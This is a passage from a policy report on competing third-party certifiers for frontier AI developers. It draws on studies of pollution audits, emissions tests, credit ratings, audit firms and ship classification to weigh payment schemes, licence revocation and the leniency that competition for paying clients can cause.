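Strausz also considers producers who stay in the market and could build their own reputations for honesty. An outside certifier can still be more trustworthy because it has future business from all of them to lose, while a bribe comes from only one at a time. Under his formula, if testing is free and bribes keep their full value, the certifier has this advantage only when there are at least three producers. So even a very small industry could benefit from an outside certifier, although the argument supports having one rather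 than several.

Restricting a certifier's other business can either strengthen or weaken its incentive to stay strict. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, a 2002 US law limited the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients. Strausz points out that this may also reduce the future income that gives an auditor a reason to stay honest. But a ban on consulting makes it harder for a client to disguise a bribe as a lucrative contract. The Under Secretary would face the same tradeoff when writing conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs.

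Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that less precise certificates can reduce the threat of capture by limiting the bribes a certifier could obtain. For example, if a certificate shows only that a developer has passed, a weak developer can't pay for an exceptionally high score. But a pass would still be worth a lot if it brought legal protection, and vague reports would make it harder for outsiders to notice a careless assessment.

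### Paying certifiers to find problems, or not to miss them

If reputation is too weak, government could pay certifiers to be strict. *Both eyes open* compares two ways of doing this. A "bounty" rewards a private regulator each time it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator fails to catch unsafe conduct.

Each regulator in the model first chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. High-quality regulators pay for better tools and staff, while low-quality regulators save that money and catch no unsafe companies. Each company sees its regulator's choice, then chooses to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only if its regulator is high-quality. Unsafe companies develop AI faster but risk a disaster, and regulators slow down the ones they catch.

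The table shows what each type of regulator earns under the model's main settings. High quality costs the regulator one unit more than low quality, the government payment is 1.2 units, and a high-quality regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company.

| Company behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
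| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why bounties fail. When a regulator invests in good tools, these companies become safe, so the regulator has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. It loses one unit, while a low-quality regulator loses nothing. A larger bounty would not help, because the regulator would still earn no bounty from companies that behave well when watched. A bounty of ten units would make high quality profitable if companies were always unsafe.

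Bounties could also tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent problems. *Both eyes open* warns that a reputation system might do the same if regulators won future work mainly by reporting unsafe companies. A certifier that had deterred bad conduct would then look less useful than one that kept finding it.

With vigilant payments, a high-quality regulator keeps its payment when companies behave safely, while a low-quality regulator loses its payment when it misses unsafe conduct. In the bottom row, a high-quality regulator now earns 0.2 units more than a low-quality one, so a regulator has a reason to invest in quality even if it never catches anyone. In general, if low-quality regulators detect nothing, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being a high-quality regulator.

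The top row shows a weakness of vigilant payments. If companies are safe whatever the regulator does, a low-quality regulator keeps the payment and avoids the cost of good tools. In the simulations, regulators sometimes become complacent, and unsafe companies can then return. Vigilant payments also do little when companies are always unsafe, because even a high-quality regulator often misses something and loses its payment. As a result, many regulators choose high quality when society would benefit from it, but not all do.

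Raising the payment would encourage more regulators to invest. But in the model, the risk is sometimes low enough that society would prefer faster development, and larger payments can then lead to excessive regulation. Excessive regulation is less of a concern if an AI disaster would mainly hurt people outside the company.

#### The government has to notice what regulators miss

A vigilant payment works only if someone discovers the regulator's mistakes. *Both eyes open* says that the government must be able to monitor AI companies independently, and it assumes in its calculations that a regulator always loses its payment after missing unsafe conduct. If the government instead discovers a mistake with probability *m*, the payment must exceed the extra cost of strictness divided by *m*, which makes the scheme much more expensive when *m* is small.

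Suppose a strict assessment costs a certifier $1 million more per client than a lenient one and creates a one-in-three chance of losing the client's $3 million contribution. Strictness then costs an average of $2 million per client. If the government always discovers mistakes, a payment of just over $2 million is enough to keep the certifier strict. The payment must exceed $4 million if the government discovers half of them, and $20 million if it discovers one in ten. For six clients, $20 million each comes to $120 million a year. Spending more on the government's own experts could be cheaper.

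Certifiers would also have to accept the financial risk. *Both eyes open* notes that private regulators may not enter a market in which one failure could ruin them. A certifier with 200 clients could afford the repayment for one missed problem, but for a certifier with two clients it could be a large part of yearly income. Smaller penalties would attract more certifiers but give them less reason to be careful.

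#### From 50 companies to six

The model's 50 regulators and 50 companies learn gradually by trying strategies and copying others that do better. The comparison between bounties and vigilant payments does not depend on those numbers, because it rests on what one regulator can expect when companies respond to its choice. Even a lone certifier would gain nothing from a bounty if it expected companies to behave safely when observed.

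The simulated path to better regulation is much less informative about a small market. A certifier with one or two rivals has few examples to copy, and chance has more influence on which strategies spread. In the model's formula, a new strategy that is exactly as profitable as the existing one has a 2% chance of spreading from a single regulator to all 50. With three regulators, the chance is 33%. A bad testing habit could therefore spread to every certifier by chance. The paper also acknowledges that large companies may plan ahead instead of learning by imitation. Six frontier developers would probably negotiate with their certifiers and anticipate their reactions.

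The model also leaves out several pressures that come from having few clients. It assigns companies to regulators, so a company can't punish a strict regulator by leaving. Regulators in the model don't depend on particular clients for a large share of their income, and the model doesn't include capture. *Both eyes open* argues that capture would be less likely in a regulatory market than under a single regulator, because a company would struggle to collude with most of its many possible regulators. That protection largely disappears if there are only two or three certifiers.

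The model therefore supports vigilant payments more strongly than it supports competition. It gives a good reason to pay certifiers for work that prevents unsafe conduct, but it can't show that a few competing certifiers would stay independent.

### Would the government really revoke a licence?

Ball relies on a harsher penalty. When a certifier loses its licence, its clients lose their safe harbour, which should stop developers from crowding into the most lenient certifier. Suppose Companies A and B use the same certifier. If B's poorly supervised model causes a major harm, the certifier can lose its licence, and A then loses its legal protection even if it did nothing wrong. Both companies therefore have a reason to choose a certifier that is strict with everyone.

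Having few clients could help in one way, by letting the clients watch one another. A developer that shares its certifier with two other companies may know their products and safety practices quite well, but it couldn't keep track of 199 others. It might notice that a rival was getting an easy assessment and complain or leave. However, competing developers keep much of the relevant evidence secret, so each would still depend heavily on what the certifier told it.

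The threat of revocation also has to be believable. If two certifiers had three clients each, revoking one certifier's licence would remove the safe harbour from half of the industry's six frontier developers. With three certifiers of equal size it would affect a third of them, and with only one it would affect all six. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and says it should therefore be limited to serious misconduct. In a small market, the government might hesitate even then, because it would be punishing several of the country's leading AI companies for one certifier's failure while officials worry about competition with China.

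A rough example shows how much this hesitation matters. Suppose losing the safe harbour would cost a developer $1 billion, and its certifier has a 2% chance each year of committing misconduct serious enough to justify revocation. If the commission would act half the time, the developer's expected loss is $10 million a year. If the usual fee is $5 million, switching to a cheaper certifier could not save that much. If the commission would act only 5% of the time, the expected loss is $1 million a year, which a developer might accept in return for a lower fee or an earlier product release.

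Developers could even be safer from the penalty if many of them chose the same certifier. Ball expects them to avoid a lenient certifier because they could all lose protection together. But revocation would be more disruptive if four of six developers had chosen the same certifier than if only one had. The government would then have a stronger reason to give the certifier another chance, and developers could anticipate this.

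Revoking a certifier's licence would be easier if its clients could quickly move to another, which is one reason Hadfield and Clark want several private regulators. But the other certifiers would need spare staff as well as licences. Suppose each developer needs a team of ten assessors. If three certifiers have two clients each and one closes, each of the remaining two must grow from 20 assessors to 30. If there are only two certifiers, with three clients each, the survivor must grow from 30 to 60 and would become a monopoly. It could hire people from the certifier that closed, but it would still have to negotiate access to the developers' secrets and check the earlier assessments.

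The government could allow a grace period in which clients kept their safe harbour while they looked for a new certifier. This would make revocation easier to use, but clients who could find a new certifier in time would lose little by having chosen a lenient one. The lenient certifier would still lose its business, so the threat of revocation would deter certifiers more than the developers who choose them.

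Under a mandatory scheme, the government would face a similar problem if it closed a certifier. The certifier's clients would lose a service that the law required them to buy, and officials would have to either excuse them temporarily or penalise them for a shortage the government had caused. The exception in the accountants' ethics code addresses a comparable shortage by letting a dependent auditor stay.

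Smaller penalties would be easier to impose. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government can attach conditions to a licence or suspend it, whereas Ball would give his commission narrow powers, mainly to investigate certifiers and to grant or revoke their licences. A commission that could fine a certifier or stop it from taking new clients could act without disrupting half the industry. But the fine would have to exceed what the certifier gained by being lenient, and a certifier with only two clients might not survive paying it.

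## What happens when certifiers compete for clients who pay them?

In several industries, certifiers have reported too favourably on the clients that choose and pay them, and in some cases more competition seems to have made this worse. The best evidence comes from pollution audits, car emissions tests and credit ratings. Those markets differ from frontier AI in how many clients there are, how settled the tests are and how soon mistakes are discovered, so some of the findings apply to AI much better than others.

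### Taking the choice of auditor away from the client

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor makes three visits of about a day each, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the plant and the regulator.

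The rules were strict on paper, but the regulator had so little faith in the audits that it barely reviewed them. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

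The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
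4. In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard.

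The new system reduced these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported more pollution when the plant had not hired it, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change.

Plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group explain part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more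 than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

#### Which of the four changes worked?

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because treated plants received them as a package. The accuracy bonuses are a partial exception, since they started a year later. Reported pollution at treated plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonuses began. That suggests the bonuses had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise when they started, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the jump.

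The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. Under the old system, auditors that had recently had a client re-checked reported more accurately. The data don't isolate the effect of random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue, plausibly but without measuring it, that each measure would have done little alone. An auditor on a higher fee could pocket the money if nobody checked its work, and a lenient auditor would still attract clients if plants could choose.

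The new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings at treated plants as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges.

More importantly for AI, the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditor, but not how many auditors competed for work. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the client-pays model with weak oversight, but it provides little evidence about whether two certifiers would be more honest than ten.

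### More rivals, more passes

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, looked directly at the number of competitors, using records of 28 million emissions tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 private facilities in New York State, mostly repair shops. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so facilities couldn't attract customers with lower prices but could attract them by passing their cars. A repair shop earns far more from a customer's later repairs than from the test, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

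The researchers counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, an average of 1.6, and compared pass rates after adjusting for area and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Pass rates were 0.089 percentage points higher for each extra rival. Since only about 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one fewer failure in every 80 for each rival. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and further rivals were still linked to higher pass rates up to the fifth or sixth. Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if every facility had been a local monopoly.

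A higher pass rate could have an innocent explanation, such as mechanics in busy districts being better at repairs. Three further comparisons make leniency more likely:

- Some facilities, such as those run by police departments and utilities, test only their own fleets. They had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more facilities nearby.
- The test was easier to cheat for cars built before 2001. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes, but this also resets its self-checks, which take a lot of driving to complete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on older cars and only one on newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for older cars and by almost nothing for newer ones.
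- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch facilities, and competition had no clear effect on their pass rates.

New facilities reacted most strongly to competition. Each nearby rival was associated with an increase of about 0.29 points in a new facility's pass rate, compared with 0.07 for an established one. New facilities without rivals were stricter than established facilities. New facilities probably became lenient under competition because they needed customers quickly, as about three-quarters closed within two years. A new AI certifier looking for its first client would be under similar pressure, which is a problem for any plan that relies on new entrants to keep the market competitive.

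Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not be causal, because facilities choose where to open. The pattern appeared despite fairly active enforcement. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover inspections of testing facilities, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

New York and the Gujarat trial both fixed the price of an inspection, but the results were very different. New York's drivers could still choose their inspector, so inspectors competed by being lenient. In Gujarat, treated plants lost that choice. A minimum fee for AI certifiers could therefore protect their income while giving developers more reason to choose a certifier for its leniency.

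### Credit ratings

Credit ratings run from AAA to D for default, and bonds rated BBB− or higher count as "investment grade". Many pension funds and money market funds may buy only investment-grade bonds, and regulators let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated ones. An issuer therefore often needs a good rating to borrow cheaply, whether or not investors trust the agency.

Investors originally paid for credit ratings. By the early 1970s, cheap photocopying had made it easy to share ratings without paying, and the agencies had begun charging issuers instead. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, report that in 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, a $500 million bond would bring in $212,500. S&P, Moody's and Fitch together had over 90%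 of the market.

An issuer shops for ratings by approaching several agencies and publishing only the most favourable results. This is difficult with ordinary corporate bonds, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every one sold publicly in the United States. If a company won't pay, the agencies can work from its published accounts and release a rating anyway. Shopping is much easier with structured products, which are securities built from pools of mortgages or other debts. Their issuers can block an unwelcome rating by withholding the data an agency needs.

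#### What happened when Fitch grew

Fitch was a small agency until it began to expand through mergers in the late 1990s. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could compare how S&P and Moody's behaved under different levels of competition.

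As Fitch gained share in an industry, the two older agencies gave higher ratings there, and their ratings tracked bond yields less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

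Becker and Milbourn checked several other explanations. Fitch did not grow faster in industries that were borrowing more or earning higher profits. Default had not become harder to predict, since ordinary accounting figures predicted it as well as before. Rating shopping could not explain the result, because S&P and Moody's continued to rate nearly all the bonds. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting, as some theoretical models predict.

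Their conclusion is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the same expansion. After controlling for unobserved industry conditions that might have affected both Fitch's growth and the ratings, they found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels. Research on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

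#### The ratings behind the 2008 crisis

Before 2008, investment banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments. Investors with senior claims were paid first, and credit rating agencies gave most of these claims AAA ratings, so even cautious funds could buy them. Issuers of debt paid the agencies nearly $5 billion in 2006, according to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*.

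The agencies kept giving top ratings for months after the housing market began to fall. In July 2007 Moody's and S&P began downgrading these securities in large numbers. Many investors could no longer hold them and had to sell, and the market for them collapsed. A US Senate inquiry concluded that the downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, were "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis" (Insurance Journal, 2011).

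*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, named the conflict of interest in issuer-paid ratings as one significant cause of the inaccurate ratings. Another cause was that the agencies used new models based on limited historical data, mostly from years of rising house prices, so even an honest analyst could have been badly wrong.

However, ignorance does not explain everything. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the business-oriented team that issued them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so someone inside the agency apparently had a better estimate than the one investors saw.

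The crisis is also a reason not to rely on market concentration to keep rating agencies honest. There were only three large agencies, and they had a lot to lose. Moody's annual revenue had grown from $457 million in 1997 to about $2.3 billion in 2007. Duflo and colleagues think concentration can strengthen the incentive to be accurate, but they conclude from recent American experience that it is not enough without oversight.

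The agencies also kept their position after the failure. The Center for Public Integrity (2014) noted that Pimco, the world's largest bond investor, still required S&P and Moody's ratings for many of its investments, although its chairman had ridiculed both agencies in 2007. Congress ordered reforms in 2010, but the Securities and Exchange Commission still hadn't finished many of them four years later. It adopted a large set of new rules in August 2014, but issuers still choose and pay their agencies.

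### Where competition or reputation helped

Becker and Milbourn also describe a more encouraging study, by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. Most of Fitch's growth came later, so the two findings are compatible. Moody's and S&P, both profitable, may have protected their reputations until competition from Fitch reduced the reward for doing so.

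Competition seems to have made insurance company ratings more accurate. A.M. Best was the established agency, and a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that the content of ratings improved after S&P entered the market. This finding depends on a particular model of what the correct ratings should have been. But the study examines a move from one certifier to two, which is close to the choice facing a legislature in a small AI market. The finding conflicts with the New York study, where the first rival had the largest harmful effect.

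Competition among stock analysts also seems to help, according to work by Hong and Kacperczyk that Becker and Milbourn cite. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and those investors learn within months whether a forecast was right. A bond-rating agency is paid by the company it rates, and may wait ten or twenty years to see whether a bond is repaid.

Competition can reduce misconduct in business generally. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which companies facing more competition tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Companies that behaved badly went on to lose ground to rivals, but this effect was significant only in competitive markets. That makes sense if customers dislike the misconduct, but in certification the customer may reward it. For example, a driver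 whose car pollutes too much benefits from a dishonest emissions test.

The readers of a certificate don't always demand accuracy either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. A hospital that has already built its systems around an AI model might likewise not want the model to lose its certificate.

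### How well do these findings apply to frontier AI?

The table compares the main features of each market. The figure for frontier AI is the estimate for the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

| Market | Clients | Method | How mistakes come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | 473 plants in the trial | Standard measurements | Re-checks within weeks |
| Emissions tests in New York | Millions of drivers | Standard computer test | Undercover inspections |
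| Corporate bond ratings | Thousands of companies | Judgement based on long records | Defaults over many years |
| Mortgage security ratings | A fairly small group of banks | New models with little history | Many failures at once |
| Frontier AI certification | 5–8 developers | Unsettled | Some flaws within days, others perhaps never |

#### A few large clients

The average New York facility carried out about 600 tests a year, so one driver was a tiny part of its business. Competition still seems to have made facilities more lenient. A certifier that gets half its income from one developer has much more reason to be lenient with that developer. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same company was larger when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at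 stake.

On the other hand, a small market is easier for regulators to monitor. New York's facilities carried out about 7 million tests a year, far more than any agency could repeat. The FRONTIER Act would require only 10 to 16 regular IVO reports a year, so officials could read every one closely. Repeating a fifth of the assessments, as in Gujarat, would mean redoing two or three a year.

But officials can learn little about a certifier's general honesty from a few reports. Suppose a strict certifier misses a serious problem in 10% of its assessments and a lax one in 30%, and the government eventually discovers every miss. If each writes four reports a year, the strict certifier has a 34% chance of missing at least one problem, and the lax one has a 24% chance of missing none. A bonus or penalty based on one year's results would often go to the wrong certifier. In Gujarat, by contrast, the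 researchers could average readings for nine pollutants across an auditor's plants.

#### Unsettled tests

Gujarat's auditors and the colleges used the same instruments and procedures at the same places, so a consistent gap between their readings was strong evidence of false reporting. Two honest AI certifiers, however, could reach different conclusions because they used different tests or spent different amounts of time trying to break a model's safeguards. A lenient certifier could therefore defend a weak assessment as a reasonable technical choice.

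The New York results suggest that this freedom makes competition more dangerous, since rivals mattered mainly for cars whose tests were easy to manipulate. Frontier AI assessment leaves far more room for judgement than either version of that test. The mortgage ratings are a closer match, because the agencies were using new methods and the issuers controlled much of the information. AI developers also control access to their internal models, so another certifier could not publish a full assessment without their consent, whereas S&P and Moody's can do so for an ordinary corporate bond without the issuer's consent.

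However, these studies measured honesty and accuracy, not whether competition produced better methods, and Gujarat and New York prescribed the tests in advance. The evidence here supports the view that a market can make certifiers more lenient, but doesn't settle whether it could also make them more inventive, as Hadfield and Clark hope.

#### Rare and late mistakes

A re-check in Gujarat could expose a false reading within days. Similar checks can test only part of an AI certifier's work. When a developer releases a model, outside researchers often find ways around its safeguards quickly, which can embarrass a certifier that called them strong. Outside researchers can't test a model that only the developer's staff use, and they can't easily test a claim that a model won't escape human control. The worst failures may never happen even if the assessment was careless, so a long record without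 a disaster is poor evidence that a certifier is good.

Mortgage securities rated AAA looked safe while house prices rose, and then many failed at the same time for the same reason. If AI certifiers relied on similar tests, they could all miss the same danger. The studies that found competition helped are less relevant here, particularly those on stock analysts, who get frequent feedback and aren't paid by the companies they assess.

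Gujarat's combination of selecting auditors independently, paying them adequately and checking their work is the lesson that applies best, because auditors face the same conflict of interest whatever they measure. The size of the improvement would not carry over, though. Honest reports also changed the plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to impose severe penalties. The FRONTIER Act reserves suspension for imminent catastrophic risks, so more honest certifiers might have little effect on how a developer handled the less urgent problems they found.

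## How have certification markets in other industries fared?

Several competing certifiers have survived in company auditing, ship classification, medical devices and electrical product testing, which all have hundreds or thousands of customers. Aircraft certification has about as few large customers as frontier AI, and it has no competing certifiers. Instead, the US regulator lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking.

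How many certifiers a market supports depends not only on the number of customers but also on the size of each job, the cost of writing standards and the ease of changing certifier. Four firms dominate the audits of Britain's 350 largest listed companies, while more than 60 societies certify the world's ships.

### Company audits: hundreds of clients, four large firms

In a statutory audit, an outside accounting firm checks a company's accounts because the law requires it. The company's directors choose the firm, subject to a shareholder vote, and the company pays it. In Britain the strictest rules apply to audits of "public interest entities", which are mainly banks, insurers and companies with listed shares or bonds.

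The Financial Reporting Council regulates these auditors. Its *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) reports that 40 firms audited public interest entities in 2024, but only 16 of them did more than ten such audits. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, earned 91% of the fees. In the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, they did 87% of the audits and earned 98% of the £1.37 billion in fees. PwC had the largest share, with 28% of the audits.

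On these figures, Big Four firms earned an average of about £4.4 million per FTSE 350 audit, and smaller firms about £0.6 million. Smaller firms have therefore entered this market mainly by auditing the index's smaller companies.

The Big Four accounting firms dominate audits of large multinationals mainly because of the size of the job. A bank or oil company with subsidiaries in dozens of countries needs an auditor with staff and industry specialists in most of them. The UK's Financial Reporting Council says that even the larger of the remaining firms struggle against the Big Four's scale, expertise and access to investment. Directors also have little to gain from hiring a less familiar firm, because shareholders will blame them if that firm misses something.

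Independence rules narrow the choice further, because a firm generally can't audit a company that buys certain kinds of consulting from it. If a company uses one of the Big Four as its auditor and two others as consultants, it may have only one left to switch to. AI developers could have the same problem, since several large accounting firms sell or use their products.

British law requires public interest entities to invite bids for their audit at least every 10 years and to change auditor after 20. In 2024, 29 FTSE 350 companies (about 8%) changed auditor, all from one Big Four firm to another. At that rate, six AI developers would together change certifier about once every two years.

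Smaller firms have done better outside the FTSE 350. Their share of all audits of public interest entities rose from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024. However, the FRC still finds a gap in quality between the largest firms and the rest. It plans to give some smaller firms lighter inspection and supervision during 2026 and 2027 if they invest in their quality systems. The regulator is thus accepting less scrutiny of firms with weaker records in the hope of more competitors later. FRC (2025) also reports that the number of registered audit firms is falling, although firms outside the Big Four held 48 FTSE 350 audits, up from 41 in 2023.

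#### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Eight large firms dominated international auditing until the late 1980s, and mergers reduced them to five by 1998. One of the five, Arthur Andersen, had about 85,000 staff and annual revenue of $9.3 billion. It audited Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. This was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below the 15% limit in the international ethics code. But Enron mattered much more to the Houston office that ran the audit and to the partners in charge of it. A firm can therefore stay within a firm-wide limit on fee dependence while the people who sign the opinion are under pressure. If Deloitte certified one AI developer, its total revenue would be weak evidence that the team doing the work was independent.

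In March 2002 federal prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. Clients began leaving before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

Andersen's collapse supports the argument that a certifier has a lot to lose from a scandal. Its clients could replace it quickly because rival firms hired many of its partners and staff and took on the clients they served. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2003 that 87% of the 1,085 former Andersen clients it studied had moved to the remaining Big Four. Only one client with assets above $5 billion chose a smaller firm.

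Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limited auditors' consulting. The act also created a public board to inspect auditors, ending the profession's self-regulation in the United States. It made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor.

The collapse also made it harder to punish the remaining firms. In 2005 KPMG admitted helping rich clients evade tax through sham investments. Prosecutors accepted a $456 million payment and an outside monitor instead of indicting the firm itself, probably to avoid leaving large companies with only three auditors. A government that licensed two or three AI certifiers would face this problem from the start.

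### Ship classification: many societies, one worldwide fleet

A classification society writes technical rules for ships, approves their designs, and inspects them during construction and throughout their working lives. A ship that meets the rules is "in class". The country where a ship is registered, called its flag state, often also authorises the society to check that the ship complies with international safety treaties. The shipyard or shipowner pays the society for this work.

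Demand for ship classification comes from both governments and insurers. *EU Recognised Organisations and Mutual Recognition* (2026), from IUMI, the international association of marine insurers, notes that insurance conditions usually require a ship to be classed by a society the insurer has approved. An owner who chose a lenient society might therefore be unable to insure the ship.

The leading ship classification societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS's *Annual Review 2024* (2025) counts a world fleet of 73,148 ships. IACS's 12 members class 78% of those ships and 94% of the fleet's gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. More than 50 other societies compete for the rest.

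No ship classification society dominates the market. At the end of 2024, the fleets of the four largest members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) were within 5% of one another by tonnage. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) has since moved ahead of the Norwegian society DNV, according to iMarine's *2025 Top 10 Classification Societies Revealed*. ABS's *Annual Review 2025* puts its fleet at 312 million gross tons, or about a fifth of the world total. The smallest IACS member classes about 100 ships.

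Small ship classification societies can survive partly because each ship is a separate job. A society can start with a few ships and add more, and an owner can use several societies for one fleet. Many also began as national institutions and still get business from their home country's government and shipowners.

The members also share technical work. They set common minimum requirements that each must put into its own rules, and their joint work in 2024 took almost 100 person-years, or about eight people per society if spread evenly. The budget given earlier for an AI certifier is based on 10 to 20 researchers to build and renew tests, and each competing certifier would have to hire its own.

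But an association that writes the standards can also keep rivals out. In 2009 the European Commission was concerned that IACS might have prevented other societies from joining, taking part in its technical working groups or seeing the background to its rules. IACS promised to publish membership criteria based on quality and to open its working groups and documents to outsiders. The European Commission's *Commission paves way for more competition in ship classification market* (2009) says that these commitments ended the investigation without a finding on whether IACS had broken the law. Societies from India, Croatia, Poland and Turkey have since joined. DNV merged with Germanischer Lloyd in 2013, and IACS removed the Russian register in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

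#### Mutual recognition stops at the dangerous parts

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark suggest that one country could accept tests that a private regulator carried out in another. Ship classification has a limited version of this. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009), classification societies that the EU recognises must agree on when to accept one another's certificates for materials, equipment and components, using the most demanding of their standards as the reference. A society that finds a part doesn't match its certificate may refuse to allow it on board, but must tell the others why.

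Ship classification societies have sorted components into six levels of safety importance. Recognition of each other's certificates is largely undisputed for the two lowest levels, and the societies have been considering the third. The International Union of Marine Insurance (IUMI) opposes going further, arguing that the society responsible for a ship should inspect its critical parts itself, because otherwise neither the society nor the insurer can judge the ship's quality. In February 2026 a new EU maritime strategy raised the possibility of wider recognition, and insurers fear that it could eventually cover engines and propellers.

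An AI certifier could similarly accept another certifier's routine test of a filter or monitoring software. It would have more trouble accepting another's judgement that a model would not help with weapons, because it would be responsible for a conclusion it had not checked.

#### How an owner changes society

In December 1999 the oil tanker *Erika* broke up off the coast of Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Four classification societies had certified it at different times. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* relays the complaint that owners could "class-hop" between societies too easily. The Italian society RINA had inspected the ship in 1999. *Erika*, published by ITIC, an insurer of marine professionals, reports that court-appointed experts blamed severe corrosion in the ballast tanks and thought RINA should have detected it. Gard's *A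 sea change* describes how France's highest court held RINA, the oil company Total and two managers criminally liable in 2012.

Unlike Andersen, RINA survived, and it remains the eighth-largest classification society by tonnage. A serious failure therefore doesn't necessarily drive a certifier out of business, even in a market with several alternatives.

The current controls let an owner leave a society but make it hard to leave a ship's defects behind. IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) sets out the process:

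1. The owner authorises the new society to obtain the ship's status from the old one. The new society must send its request within two working days.
2. The old society has another two working days to list overdue inspections and any repairs it has demanded. It must make the detailed survey records available within a month.
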